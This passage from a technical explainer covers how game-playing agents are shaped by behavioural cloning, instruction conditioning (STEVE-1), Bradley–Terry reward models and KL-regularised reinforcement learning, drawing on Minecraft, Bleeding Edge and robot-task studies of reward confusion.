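After fine-tuning on the early-game videos, Baker and colleagues saw the agent use its existing skills better, but they saw no new behaviour. After fine-tuning on the house-building recordings, the agent also made wooden tools, which take a proficient player about 1.2 minutes from the start of a game, and stone tools, which take about 2.3 minutes.

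The figure of 213 is so large partly because the base agent made very few crafting tables. It works out at about 40 an hour, which is several times what the contractors made in ordinary play and more than a player has much use for. The house-building recordings all started in a new world and lasted no more than 20 minutes, so the agent learned what these contractors did early on but may not have learned when to stop. It may have kept repeating the opening of the game throughout an hour-long test.

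### Selection or new learning

The early-game result is close to pure selection, because the agent had already trained on every one of those clips and fine-tuning mainly gave them more weight. It also makes sense that the gains were modest. A test game begins in a new world with an empty inventory, and an ideal clone would recognize this and already give most weight to opening play. Fine-tuning could add only what the real agent had failed to work out from the screen.

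The house-building result is harder to interpret because the recordings were new. They came from different people with a particular task, and they included the players' real keypresses instead of inferred ones. The agent could have learned to make stone tools from them, though other experiments suggest that much of the ability came from the web videos. Baker and colleagues trained base agents on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours of play, then fine-tuned each on the same 420 hours of house-building recordings. Only the agent with the most pretraining made stone tools, so the house-building recordings were not enough to teach this by themselves.

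Some of the jump at the end of that comparison could be due to network size, however. To save computing power, the team used networks with 71 million parameters for every point except the last, where they used the half-billion-parameter agent. A second result avoids this problem because it follows a single agent through pretraining. The base agent's own play stopped improving about a third of the way through, but fine-tuning later versions of it kept producing better results. The agent was evidently still learning something useful from the videos that did not show in its play until it was fine-tuned on the house-building recordings.

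Part of the gain may come from adapting to the game's appearance rather than from a change in behaviour. The contractors' recordings came from the same version of the game that the team used for testing, while web videos can look different. Before fine-tuning, the smallest network played best and the largest was worse at predicting the contractors' actions. After fine-tuning on house-building, the order reversed. Within a few steps, the networks also got better at predicting a separate set of contractor recordings that did not involve house-building. Baker and colleagues do not consider the evidence conclusive, but they suggest that the larger networks had become too specialised to the look of web video and adjusted quickly once trained on the contractors' recordings.

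So the 213-fold increase probably combines selection, new learning and adjustment to the picture. Fine-tuning a copy of the agent on 420 hours of ordinary play by the same contractors in new worlds could help separate them. Any advantage that the agent fine-tuned on house-building still had over this copy would come from the task the contractors were given.

### Choosing by instruction

Fine-tuning on a single behaviour produces an agent that does one thing. A studio that wants several behaviours would need a set of recordings and a separate agent for each. The alternative is to keep the whole mixture and give the policy an extra input, g, that tells it which behaviour to produce. The developer attaches a value of g to each recording and trains the policy with the usual cloning loss. The weight of type k then becomes:

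P(k | h, g) ∝ P(k | h) × P(g | k, h)

The first factor is the weight the agent would give type k based on the recent history alone. The second is how often that type of play comes with the instruction g. An instruction therefore works well if it reliably accompanies one behaviour in the training data and rarely accompanies others. But ordinary play logs contain no instructions.

People who post Minecraft videos often say what they are about to do, and about 17,000 hours of the footage had closed captions. Baker and colleagues split these videos into 30-second pieces and turned the captions around each piece into a vector, a list of numbers representing the meaning of the text. They then fine-tuned a smaller version of the base agent with this vector as an additional input.

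To test it, they gave the agent one of seven sentences, such as "I'm going to collect seeds", and ran 1,000 five-minute games with each. The agent gathered more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned them, and travelled farther when told to explore or find water. But they could not get it to pick flowers or hunt, and telling it to make a house had no visible effect. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and they asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone pickaxe anyway. They concluded that this control was too weak to be useful in practice.

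The formula may explain this. Suppose 95% of players with those materials make the stone pickaxe, and the words "wooden pickaxe" are five times as common in the captions of the other 5%. A caption containing those words then raises the chance that a perfect clone makes the wooden pickaxe from 5% to only about 21%. Captions are weak evidence because people also joke, greet viewers and talk about what they did earlier, so a clone is correct to give them little weight.

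### STEVE-1

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, found a more reliable source of instructions in the recordings themselves. Their agent, also called STEVE-1, is a fine-tuned version of the Minecraft base agent. It relies on MineCLIP, an existing network that turns either a piece of text or a 16-frame video clip into a vector, so that a clip and a matching description end up close together. The agent has two parts:

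p(τ, z | y) = p(z | y) × p(τ | z)

Here y is the written instruction and z is a goal, represented as a MineCLIP vector for a video clip. The first part, the prior, turns the instruction into a goal. The second part, the policy, plays to reach that goal.

To train the policy, the researchers pick a random later moment in a recording, up to 200 steps (ten seconds) ahead. They compute the vector for the 16 frames ending at that moment and attach it as the goal to every step leading up to that moment. Then they repeat the process from that point in the recording. If a player chopped down a tree, the preceding seconds become a demonstration of how to do it. This technique, called hindsight relabelling, gives every stretch of play a goal without anyone having to write one. The policy then learns to predict each action from the frames and the goal. The researchers tried several upper limits between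 100 and 400 steps, and 200 worked best. The player's current action is less related to a more distant goal.

STEVE-1's policy trained on 54 million frames, or about a month of play. About 39 million came from OpenAI's contractors, who had been building houses or trying to make a diamond pickaxe. The other 15 million came from OpenAI's trained agents, so more than a quarter of the training data was not human play. The team switched between these agents at random during a game, and sometimes spun them around, to get examples of sudden task changes.

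The prior needed much less data. The researchers wrote descriptions for 2,000 clips, each less than a second long and together under 30 minutes of play. They added 8,000 instructions written by a language model and used MineCLIP to find matching clips. Computing for the whole project cost about $60 because the base agent and MineCLIP already existed.

Even so, the policy often ignored its goal and fell back on what players usually do. The researchers corrected this with guidance, the method that Pearce and colleagues had tried on the kitchen robot. At each step, they compute the policy's scores for every action twice, once with the goal and once without it, and combine them:

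score = (1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal

A larger λ more strongly favours actions that the goal makes more likely. Suppose that, with λ at 0, the agent would dig 10% of the time without a goal and 20% of the time with the goal of getting dirt. With the same goal and λ at 3, it would dig about 74% of the time. Strong guidance ruined the agent's performance in the kitchen, where it exaggerated the response to everything the agent observed, but in STEVE-1 it exaggerates only the effect of the goal. The best results came with λ between about 5 and 7, where the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as without guidance. Performance fell at higher values.

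The table shows how STEVE-1, given the relevant written instruction, compares with two versions of OpenAI's agent.

| Measure | Times the agent without instructions | Times the agent with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 75 | 3.3 |
| Wood collected | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Seeds collected | 22 | 8.1 |
| Distance travelled | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The second comparison understates the difference, because the agent with captions had twice as long to play. The 75-fold increase in dirt is partly due to a low starting point, since an agent has little reason to collect dirt unless asked.

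Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. For tasks whose results are hard to count, they used MineCLIP to measure how close the agent's play came to the goal. This evidence is weaker than the item counts because the agent was trained on goals from the same network, so any error in MineCLIP could affect both the play and the score.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Given "get dirt", the agent collected an average of 9.2 blocks, and given a longer prompt that repeated the request in several ways, it collected 26.7. The agent also tended to interpret goals too broadly. When shown a clip of someone punching a cow, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal of any kind and punched that.

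STEVE-1 could do little that takes more than a few seconds of planning. It almost never succeeded when asked directly to build a tower or make wooden planks. When the researchers first gave it the goal of collecting the materials and then switched to the final goal, it built a tower in 50% of attempts and made planks in 70%, but here a person had worked out the plan and the agent only carried out each step. It still could not build a house or find a diamond.

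Another test of pretraining is consistent with these limits. The researchers trained one version of the policy from scratch on 100 million frames (with repeats) and started others from OpenAI's pretrained agents. The version trained from scratch learned to collect dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees. The strongest version started from an agent that OpenAI had already improved with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning took about 1% of the total computation, and Lifshitz and colleagues think most of STEVE-1's abilities came from the earlier training. If so, giving the agent a goal mostly brings out abilities it already had. They also warn that biases from pretraining can remain after this kind of fine-tuning.

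### More recent instruction-following agents

Other researchers have had a model write the instructions after the play was recorded. In *An Interactive Agent Foundation Model*, Durante, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) took 4.7 million frames of Minecraft and 2.3 million of Bleeding Edge, and used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to describe what the player was doing. They then trained an agent to predict actions with this description as its instruction. For Minecraft, they also gave GPT-4V the changes in the player's inventory, which reduced its mistakes. A wrong description weakens the link between an instruction and the behaviour it should select, just as an irrelevant caption does.

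*Game-TARS* (2025) describes a similar change on a larger scale. Its developers first trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of games. In the next stage, they put a task instruction at the start of every recording, so the model learned to predict actions for a stated task instead of just imitating the player. They also randomly changed which key performed which action. A model that had memorized the usual keys would then predict badly, so it had to read the instructions for the controls.

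*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose model. The agent can reason about what to do and talk with a user while it plays. The paper reports that it comes much closer to human performance than its predecessor across a range of 3D games. It can also learn new skills in an unfamiliar game, with Gemini setting the tasks and providing the rewards. In doing so, it learns from the results of its own play rather than only choosing among recorded behaviours.

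Another approach avoids the mixture by using no human gameplay. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding agent creates simple games, writes the instructions and programs a teacher to play each game by fixed rules, such as following the shortest path. A second agent then learns to imitate the teachers. Because each teacher acts on the instruction it receives, the labels match the play, and a program checks whether the teacher succeeded. However, the second agent gets no examples of how people play.

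Labelling recordings of people by task still leaves much of the mixture of behaviours in place. Two players can finish chopping down a tree with nearly the same picture on screen, even if one did it quickly and the other wandered about first. Hindsight relabelling gives both recordings nearly the same goal, and an agent given this goal will copy both. A developer could adjust the goal vector to favour one way of playing, or add words such as "skilfully" to the instructions, but someone would first have to judge which recordings showed the better play.

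## Learning a reward from comparisons of play

People who can't define good play can often watch two runs and pick the better one. A judge compares pairs of the agent's trajectories, and the reward model learns to give them scores that agree with the judge's choices. The trained model can then score new play without the judge, and developers can use its scores to train the policy.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and judges typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair.

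### The Bradley–Terry loss

A preference pair records which trajectory won but not by how much. To get scores from such pairs, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, review its uses in sport, psychology and machine learning. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. For trajectories A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), the model is:

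P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 3 and B scores 0, the chance that the judge prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. Scores of 103 and 100 would give the same answer, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

Jelley and colleagues train their reward model to minimize this loss, summed over all preference pairs:

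L(r) = Σ −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

| Winner's score minus loser's score | Predicted chance of the judge's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the predicted chance of the recorded preference. A pair that the model scores in the wrong order by 3 points therefore has about twenty times the effect of a pair it scores in the right order by 3 points, so training mostly corrects mistakes.

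Christiano and colleagues score every moment of a clip and add up the scores. The Bleeding Edge reward model gives a whole trajectory one score, so it can rate a trajectory as good without indicating which part made it good.

### Keeping the scores within bounds

If the judge never contradicts themselves, a network that has put every pair in the right order can keep reducing its loss by doubling all its scores. The loss approaches zero, but no finite set of scores minimises it.

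*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) cites a condition, published by Lester Ford in 1957, that must hold for finite best-fitting scores to exist. However you split the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. A trajectory that wins every comparison breaks this condition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that the classical theory does not carry over directly to reward models, because a single network produces all the scores. But a network that can order every pair correctly can still widen every gap between scores by scaling up its last layer.

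The usual remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the network's parameters. As a simple illustration, suppose there is only one pair and the penalty is 0.01 times the square of the gap itself. The sum of the loss and the penalty is then lowest at a gap of about 2.8, because widening the gap further would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the loss. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses an L2 penalty for the same reason when its items have a perfect order. Jelley and colleagues found they also needed one, because without it the scores of the best and worst trajectories became too large.

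The size of a gap therefore depends partly on the penalty, and small changes in near-certain predictions can greatly change other predictions. In a three-item example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024), a model gives A a 98.01% chance of beating C, and C a 2% chance of beating B. The formula then gives A about a 50% chance of beating B. If the first figure is 99.99%, A's chance against B rises to 99.5%.

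After training, Jelley and colleagues rescale the scores with the lowest and highest scores among the training trajectories:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This puts the training scores between 0 and 1, which gives the next stage of training a reward of predictable size. They call the step "crucial but often overlooked". The step keeps the trajectories in the same order, but the scores no longer work in the Bradley–Terry formula. The best and worst trajectories are now 1 point apart, so the formula would give only a 73% chance that the judge prefers the best one.

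### The Bleeding Edge labels

To get trajectories to compare, Jelley and colleagues ran their fine-tuned agent 2,400 times, starting each run at one of the four points, chosen at random. They used 1,000 runs for training and kept 1,400 for testing. They ranked the runs by a fixed rule, which put those that reached the preferred jumppad first, then those that reached another jumppad, then those that reached none. Within each class, shorter runs ranked higher.

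The second part of the rule matters more than it might seem. The fine-tuned agent reached the three jumppads in roughly equal shares and failed in about one run in ten. Suppose, in round numbers, that 30% of runs reach the preferred jumppad, 60% reach another and 10% reach none. Comparing every run with every other run gives these kinds of pair:

| Pair | Share of all pairs | What decides the label |
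|---|---|---|
| Both reach the preferred jumppad | 9% | Length of run |
| Both reach another jumppad | 36% | Length of run |
| One reaches the preferred jumppad, one another | 36% | Which jumppad |
| One reaches a jumppad, one reaches none | 18% | Whether it reached a jumppad |
| Neither reaches a jumppad | 1% | Mostly ties, which give no label |

Only about a third of the pairs depend on which jumppad the agent reached. The reward model can also easily detect a run's length, because the researchers pad shorter runs to 100 frames with black images. Failed runs normally continue until the time limit, so they have few or no black frames.

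A model that always ranked the shorter run higher would get all the length pairs right and nearly all the pairs with one failure. If the routes to the three jumppads take similar times, it would also get half the jumppad pairs right by chance. Its accuracy would then be about 82%, without any information about which jumppad the designer wanted. This is a fairer baseline for the Bleeding Edge results than the 50% expected from random guessing.

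Christiano and colleagues saw a related problem in their own tasks. Many of their environments ended a run when the agent died or fell over, which could reveal information about the goal. They removed these variable endings so that the agent would have to learn the goal from the comparisons.

### How much information 100 comparisons contain

Jelley and colleagues varied the amount of training data by taking subsets of the 1,000 trajectories and using all the pairs within each subset. M trajectories give up to M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 give up to 105 and 1,000 give up to 499,500. The researchers' results for about 100 comparisons therefore probably come from only about 15 trajectories.

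The comparisons are not independent, because if run A beats run B and B beats run C, the rule must also put A above C. An efficient sorting method can order 15 runs with at most 42 comparisons, and the other 63 labels follow from those. Similarly, the largest dataset has almost 500,000 comparisons but contains no more information than about 8,500 independent yes-or-no answers.

Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make 100 comparisons in less than an hour. Watching 15 runs of up to ten seconds each takes at most two and a half minutes, so a person who ranked them directly could finish well within the hour. However, the reward model is trained on only 15 examples of play, with perhaps four or five for each jumppad and one or two failures, so another 15 runs could give a noticeably different result.

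Language-model developers also turn rankings into pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked labellers to rank four to nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. They found that pairs from one ranking were so closely related that shuffling them in with the rest made the reward model overfit, or memorize its training data, in a single pass. They therefore kept the pairs from each ranking together.

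Jelley and colleagues suggest a similar method for game designers. They calculate that ranking five trajectories at once would yield four times as much information per trajectory as comparing them two at a time, but they treat all ten resulting pairs as independent. Five trajectories have 120 possible orders, or about 6.9 bits of information, so the gain is closer to 2.8 times, which would still save a lot of time.

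### Using the agent's own representations

A reward model has to pick out the relevant features of a run from up to 100 images. Learning to do this from scratch would be hard with only 15 examples. Language-model developers commonly avoid this problem by building the reward model from a copy of the language model, so that it starts with what the language model learned about text. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs from a version of GPT-3.

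Jelley and colleagues tried a version of this for games. They fed each trajectory into the fine-tuned agent and, at every step, took the 1,024 numbers that its transformer produces just before the agent chooses an action, which are its internal representation of recent play. They froze the agent so that training could not change these representations. A small network reduced each step to three numbers, and a second small network combined all the steps into one score. Together, the two networks have about 340,000 parameters, compared with 103 million in the agent.

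For comparison, they replaced the agent with a random projection, which multiplies each image's pixels by a fixed set of random weights to produce 512 numbers. These numbers keep some information about the image, but the weights are not trained on the game.

They then measured how often each reward model ranked pairs of test trajectories correctly. With the agent's representations, accuracy was just over 90% with about 100 comparisons and 100% with 500,000. Random projections did worse with every amount of data, and their results varied widely.

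So the agent's representations contain information that helps predict preferences, even though the agent learned them only to predict button presses. It is harder to tell how much of the advantage comes from imitating people, because the agent's representation at each step is twice as large as the random projection and covers up to 32 frames instead of one. The agent also processes images through many layers instead of one. A copy of the agent with random parameters would have been a closer comparison, since it would differ from the trained agent only in what it had learned.

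The 90% figure also looks less impressive because run length alone could give 82%. The 100% score is stronger evidence that the model had learned which jumppad the designer wanted.

### Mistaking the starting point for the goal

Random projections generally became more accurate with more data when the preferred jumppad was on the left. But when it was on the right, their accuracy fell as the data grew, to about 20% with the larger datasets, which is far worse than guessing.

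Jelley and colleagues suggest the cause was an imbalance in the runs. 84% of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the right jumppad began at the bottom-left starting point. They think the reward model may have learned to favour short runs from that point instead of runs that ended at the right jumppad. The models that used the agent's representations did not have this problem.

This explanation plausibly describes what could confuse the model, but it does not explain an accuracy of 20%. Favouring short runs should help, because the labels favour them too. Even if every run to the right jumppad took longer than every run to the others, a model that always ranked the shorter run higher would be correct on about 64% of pairs. Favouring the bottom-left starting point should also help, since most of the preferred runs began there. Reversing all the model's answers would make it about 80%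 accurate, so it had found a real pattern and applied it backwards. A model that ranked longer runs higher would score about 18%, but it is hard to see why training on these labels would produce that ranking.

The confusion that Jelley and colleagues describe would be more dangerous if it didn't show up in the test. If about 30% of all runs reached the right jumppad, and 84% of those began at the bottom-left point, then about 25% of all runs began there and went right. Only about 25% of runs began at that point, so nearly all of them must have gone right. A reward model could therefore do very well on the test by recognizing the starting point. Such a model would also give high scores to runs that started there and went left, if the agent ever produced them.

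The best reward models are less likely to have relied on starting point and run length, because they had perfect test scores. A model that did so would misjudge many of the right-going runs that began elsewhere, and so get roughly 3% of pairs wrong. The test score of the model trained on 100 comparisons does less to rule this out. One way to check would be to test that model only on pairs in which the run from the bottom-left point did not go right.

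*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake, where a reward model relies on something that merely accompanies the goal, reward confusion. The paper compares it with a known problem in the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that a reward model's good test score can guarantee little. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 preference pairs generated from a known true reward. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

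| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most training runs approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, when it should have rewarded being close to the mouth. The two are nearly the same until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the learned reward kept rising as the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. The test runs came from the same source as the training runs, so they rarely included this case.

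Tien and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons over a wider range of behaviour, and asking for more comparisons as training goes on. In Bleeding Edge, a wider range would mean including enough runs from every starting point to every jumppad.

### What a rule cannot test

Jelley and colleagues acknowledge that a designer's own judgements will usually be necessary and may be noisy. Their rule always gave the right answer, even when two runs differed by a tenth of a second, a difference a person would probably miss.

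A single mistake in ranking a whole set of runs can also produce many wrong labels. If a designer ranks 15 runs and accidentally puts the best one last, 14 of the 105 pairs will be wrong, all of them involving that run. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of any choice then stays between 5% and 95%, so a single wrong label can add at most about 3 to the loss. Under the loss used for Bleeding Edge, a wrong label on a pair 10 points apart would add 10.

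People also disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If each labeller independently departed from a shared standard at the same rate on every pair, each would follow it about 84% of the time, so even a reward model that had learned the standard perfectly would match a single labeller's choices only that often. The 100% accuracy in Bleeding Edge was possible because the rule labelled comparisons consistently.

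Some disagreements are about taste, and more careful labelling won't remove them. Suppose one designer prefers the most direct route and another prefers a more natural-looking one. If they label equal numbers of pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when both routes have the same score, although neither designer thinks they are equally good. The reward model can represent the two opinions separately only if it also receives information about who made each choice.

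The most important gap concerns style. A program can check where a run ended and how long it took, but a studio that could check everything it wanted this way would have little need for a learned reward. If a designer wants an agent that plays cautiously, or wanders a little like a person exploring the map, someone has to watch the runs and judge them. The Bleeding Edge rule would rank many cautious or wandering runs low because they are slow.

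## Using the reward to select one behaviour

Once a reward model can score new runs, a developer could train the agent to get the highest average score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a language model gets the highest average reward by producing its single best-scoring text every time. An agent that always started from the same point would likewise repeat its best-scoring run. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, because variety itself does not raise the average score. With an imperfect reward model, the agent might also settle on a run that the model had overrated.

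Developers usually add a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from those of an earlier policy. They then look for the policy π that maximizes this quantity:

J(π) = E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the policy before this stage of training, r(τ) is the score of trajectory τ, and E_π is the average over the new policy's trajectories. The KL term is the average of log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) over the same trajectories, so it penalises the new policy for making a trajectory more likely than it was under π₀. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty.

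### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximizes J has a simple form:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Each trajectory's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Z is the sum of these products over all trajectories, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(τ) = β log(π*(τ) / π₀(τ)) + β log Z

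Putting this expression into J gives:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes J. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the same derivation in smaller steps.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior belief about how to behave, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the new policy is the updated belief. The score has the same role as an observed choice in the novice and expert example. They wrote about text, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's trajectories.

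On this reading, two separate things can go wrong. The target mixture π* may be bad because the reward is wrong or β is badly chosen, or training may fail to reach π*. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. For example, it does not explain why the average reward in one set of language-model experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

The formula also needs some care in a game, because an agent controls only its own actions. It cannot make itself start at a more convenient point, so the formula applies separately to each starting point. Nor can it make an opponent's lucky mistake more likely. When the game responds with some randomness, the best policy has to follow a step-by-step version, which *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives:

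π*(a | h) ∝ π₀(a | h) × exp(Q*(h, a)/β)

Q*(h, a) is the agent's expected reward after taking action a, minus the KL penalty for its later choices. If the game always responds the same way to the same actions, the two versions are equivalent.

### How each mode's weight changes

Adding up the new probabilities of all the trajectories in mode k gives the mode's new weight:

w*ₖ = wₖ × Eₖ[exp(r(τ)/β)] / Z

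Eₖ is the average over the starting policy's runs in mode k. Training therefore multiplies each mode's weight by its average of exp(r/β), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A mode that starts with zero weight stays at zero, however high its reward.

Suppose an agent reaches the left jumppad in 30% of runs, the middle one in 30%, the right one in 29% and none in 11%. These shares are close to those of the fine-tuned Bleeding Edge agent. The rewards are invented for this example: 1 for the left jumppad, 0.4 for either of the others and 0 for a failure. With β at 0.5, the reward multiplies the left jumppad's share by exp(2), or about 7.4, the middle and right shares by exp(0.8), or about 2.2, and the failures by 1.

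| β | Left | Middle | Right | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 29% | 11% |
| 1 | 45% | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 18% | 18% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

The rewards are the same in every row, so a designer who wants the agent to go left nearly every time needs a low β as well as a reward for going left. The effect grows quickly as β falls because β is inside an exponential. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with β at 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward difference of only 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely outputs more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

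The middle and right jumppads stay in the ratio 30 to 29 throughout because they have the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds for any two outputs with equal rewards, whatever the value of β. When a rare output has a higher reward than a common one, β determines which is more common after training. If a route that scores 1 initially makes up 1% of runs and a route that scores 0.4 makes up 60%, the two become equally common when β is about 0.15, and the higher-scoring route is more common at any lower value.

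Because the formula averages exp(r/β) instead of the reward, it also favours modes with uneven scores. Suppose two routes are equally common and both average a reward of 0.5. One always scores 0.5, and the other scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. With β at 0.1, the uneven route ends up about 74 times as common as the steady one, because probability can shift from its low-scoring runs to its high-scoring ones. A reward model that occasionally scores a run far too high would have the same effect.

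The same multiplication changes the mixture within a mode. The Bleeding Edge labels favoured shorter runs, so a quick run to the left jumppad should score higher than a slow one. If the scores are 1 and 0.9, the odds of the quick run relative to the slow one rise by a factor of 1.2 with β at 0.5, 2.7 with β at 0.1, and about 22,000 with β at 0.01. With a very weak penalty, the agent would go left by almost exactly the fastest path it has learned. A designer who wants the left jumppad but also some natural variation could give the same reward to every run that reaches it. Those runs would then keep their original proportions relative to one another.

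GX-Chen and colleagues propose a stronger correction for lost variety. Their method gives extra reward to good outputs that the starting policy seldom produces, so all outputs scoring above a chosen threshold end up equally likely. It improved the quality and diversity of outputs from language models and from models that generate chemical structures. It may suit games less well, because two runs almost never have exactly the same button presses, and making all successful runs equally likely would also promote strange and jittery ones.

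A designer can also use the reward to produce a particular mixture. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a case with two modes, that a suitable reward makes the best policy match a chosen mixture exactly. The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the wanted probability to the current one. To raise the left jumppad's share from 30% to 60% and shrink everything else in proportion, the reward would be about 0.69β for going left and −0.56β for any other result.

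### Reinforcement learning in Bleeding Edge

Jelley and colleagues tried a KL penalty and found that they did not need one, so they trained on the scores alone. They used REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The fine-tuned agent plays a run, the reward model gives the whole run one score, and training moves the network's parameters in proportion to:

r(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …)

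The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change that most increases the quantity after it. Without the score r(τ), the formula would describe behavioural cloning on the agent's own run. The score weights this cloning, so a run that scores 1 has its full effect on the agent and a run that scores 0 has none.

The scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so even a run to the wrong jumppad usually gets some reinforcement. But the probabilities must add up to 1, so one mode can become more likely only if others become less likely. In a simplified agent that makes a single choice between the four results, the average push on a result is its share multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. With the invented rewards above, the average reward is 0.536, and the push is about +0.14 for left, −0.04 for the middle and right jumppads, and −0.06 for failures. Left therefore becomes more likely on average,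 although a single batch may push the wrong way.

REINFORCE uses the score for the whole run to train every action in it, without estimating which actions earned that score. If the agent bumps into a wall on its way to the left jumppad, training reinforces the bump along with everything else. This should even out over many runs, since bumps will be more common in slow or failed runs, which score badly. Much of the earlier work on human feedback used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more complex method that can estimate the contribution of individual actions. Jelley and colleagues chose REINFORCE because their reward arrives only at the end of a run. They also cite language-model research that found PPO unnecessarily complex for this kind of training.

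The agent played 9,600 runs, or episodes, of up to ten seconds each. The researchers updated the network after every 16 runs, for a total of 600 updates. The reward model is useful here because a person would have to watch about 27 hours of play to judge every run.

### Why the agent may not have needed a penalty

Jelley and colleagues trained only the small network that turns the transformer's output into actions. By a rough count from the layer sizes they give, this is about 1% of the agent's 103 million parameters. They suggest that this restriction kept the new policy close to the old one, as a KL penalty would.

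The explanation is plausible because freezing the earlier layers fixes how the agent represents the game, so training can only change which actions follow from that representation. If the frozen layers represent two situations almost identically, the agent's behaviour in them will tend to change together. But freezing these layers does not strictly limit how far the policy can change, because training even a single layer can make one action almost certain in every situation. The researchers could test their explanation by training all the layers, with and without a penalty, and measuring how far each policy changed.

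The task may be another reason. If the agent already goes left in 30% of runs, and training makes it go left every time without changing how it gets there, the KL divergence for the whole run is log(1/0.30), or about 1.2. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be only 0.12, while the average reward in the worked example would rise by 0.46, so a moderate penalty would have made little difference to the result. A harder task may require a larger change in behaviour, and Baker and colleagues found that their Minecraft agent needed a penalty.

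Training in Bleeding Edge was also short, and stopping after 600 updates may have had a similar effect to a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in language models, once the policy has moved a certain distance, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early.

Without any restraint, longer training would push the agent towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest, even when the score is wrong. If this happens, Jelley and colleagues recommend either adding a penalty for moving away from the original policy, or collecting new preferences on the agent's latest behaviour and retraining the reward model. They note that the developers of Llama 2, a language model, went through five versions of their reward model.

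### Teaching the agent to go left

The researchers trained agents to go to the left jumppad using reward models trained on 100 to 500,000 comparisons. Every reward model made the agent go left consistently, though this took most of the 600 updates. Reward models trained on more comparisons generally gave better results.

A reward model trained on about 100 comparisons was good enough because REINFORCE needs it to score left-going runs higher on average, even if it misjudges some individual runs. If the model sometimes ranks a slow left-going run above a fast one, the agent still learns to go left. Random errors also tend to cancel out over 9,600 runs, but consistent errors would not, because they would repeatedly steer the agent in the same wrong direction.

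The result is better evidence of what this small reward model learned than its test accuracy, because run length alone could explain much of that accuracy. A reward model that had learned only to prefer short runs would have trained the agent to hurry to whichever jumppad was quickest to reach. Unless that was the left one, the model must have learned something about the destination.

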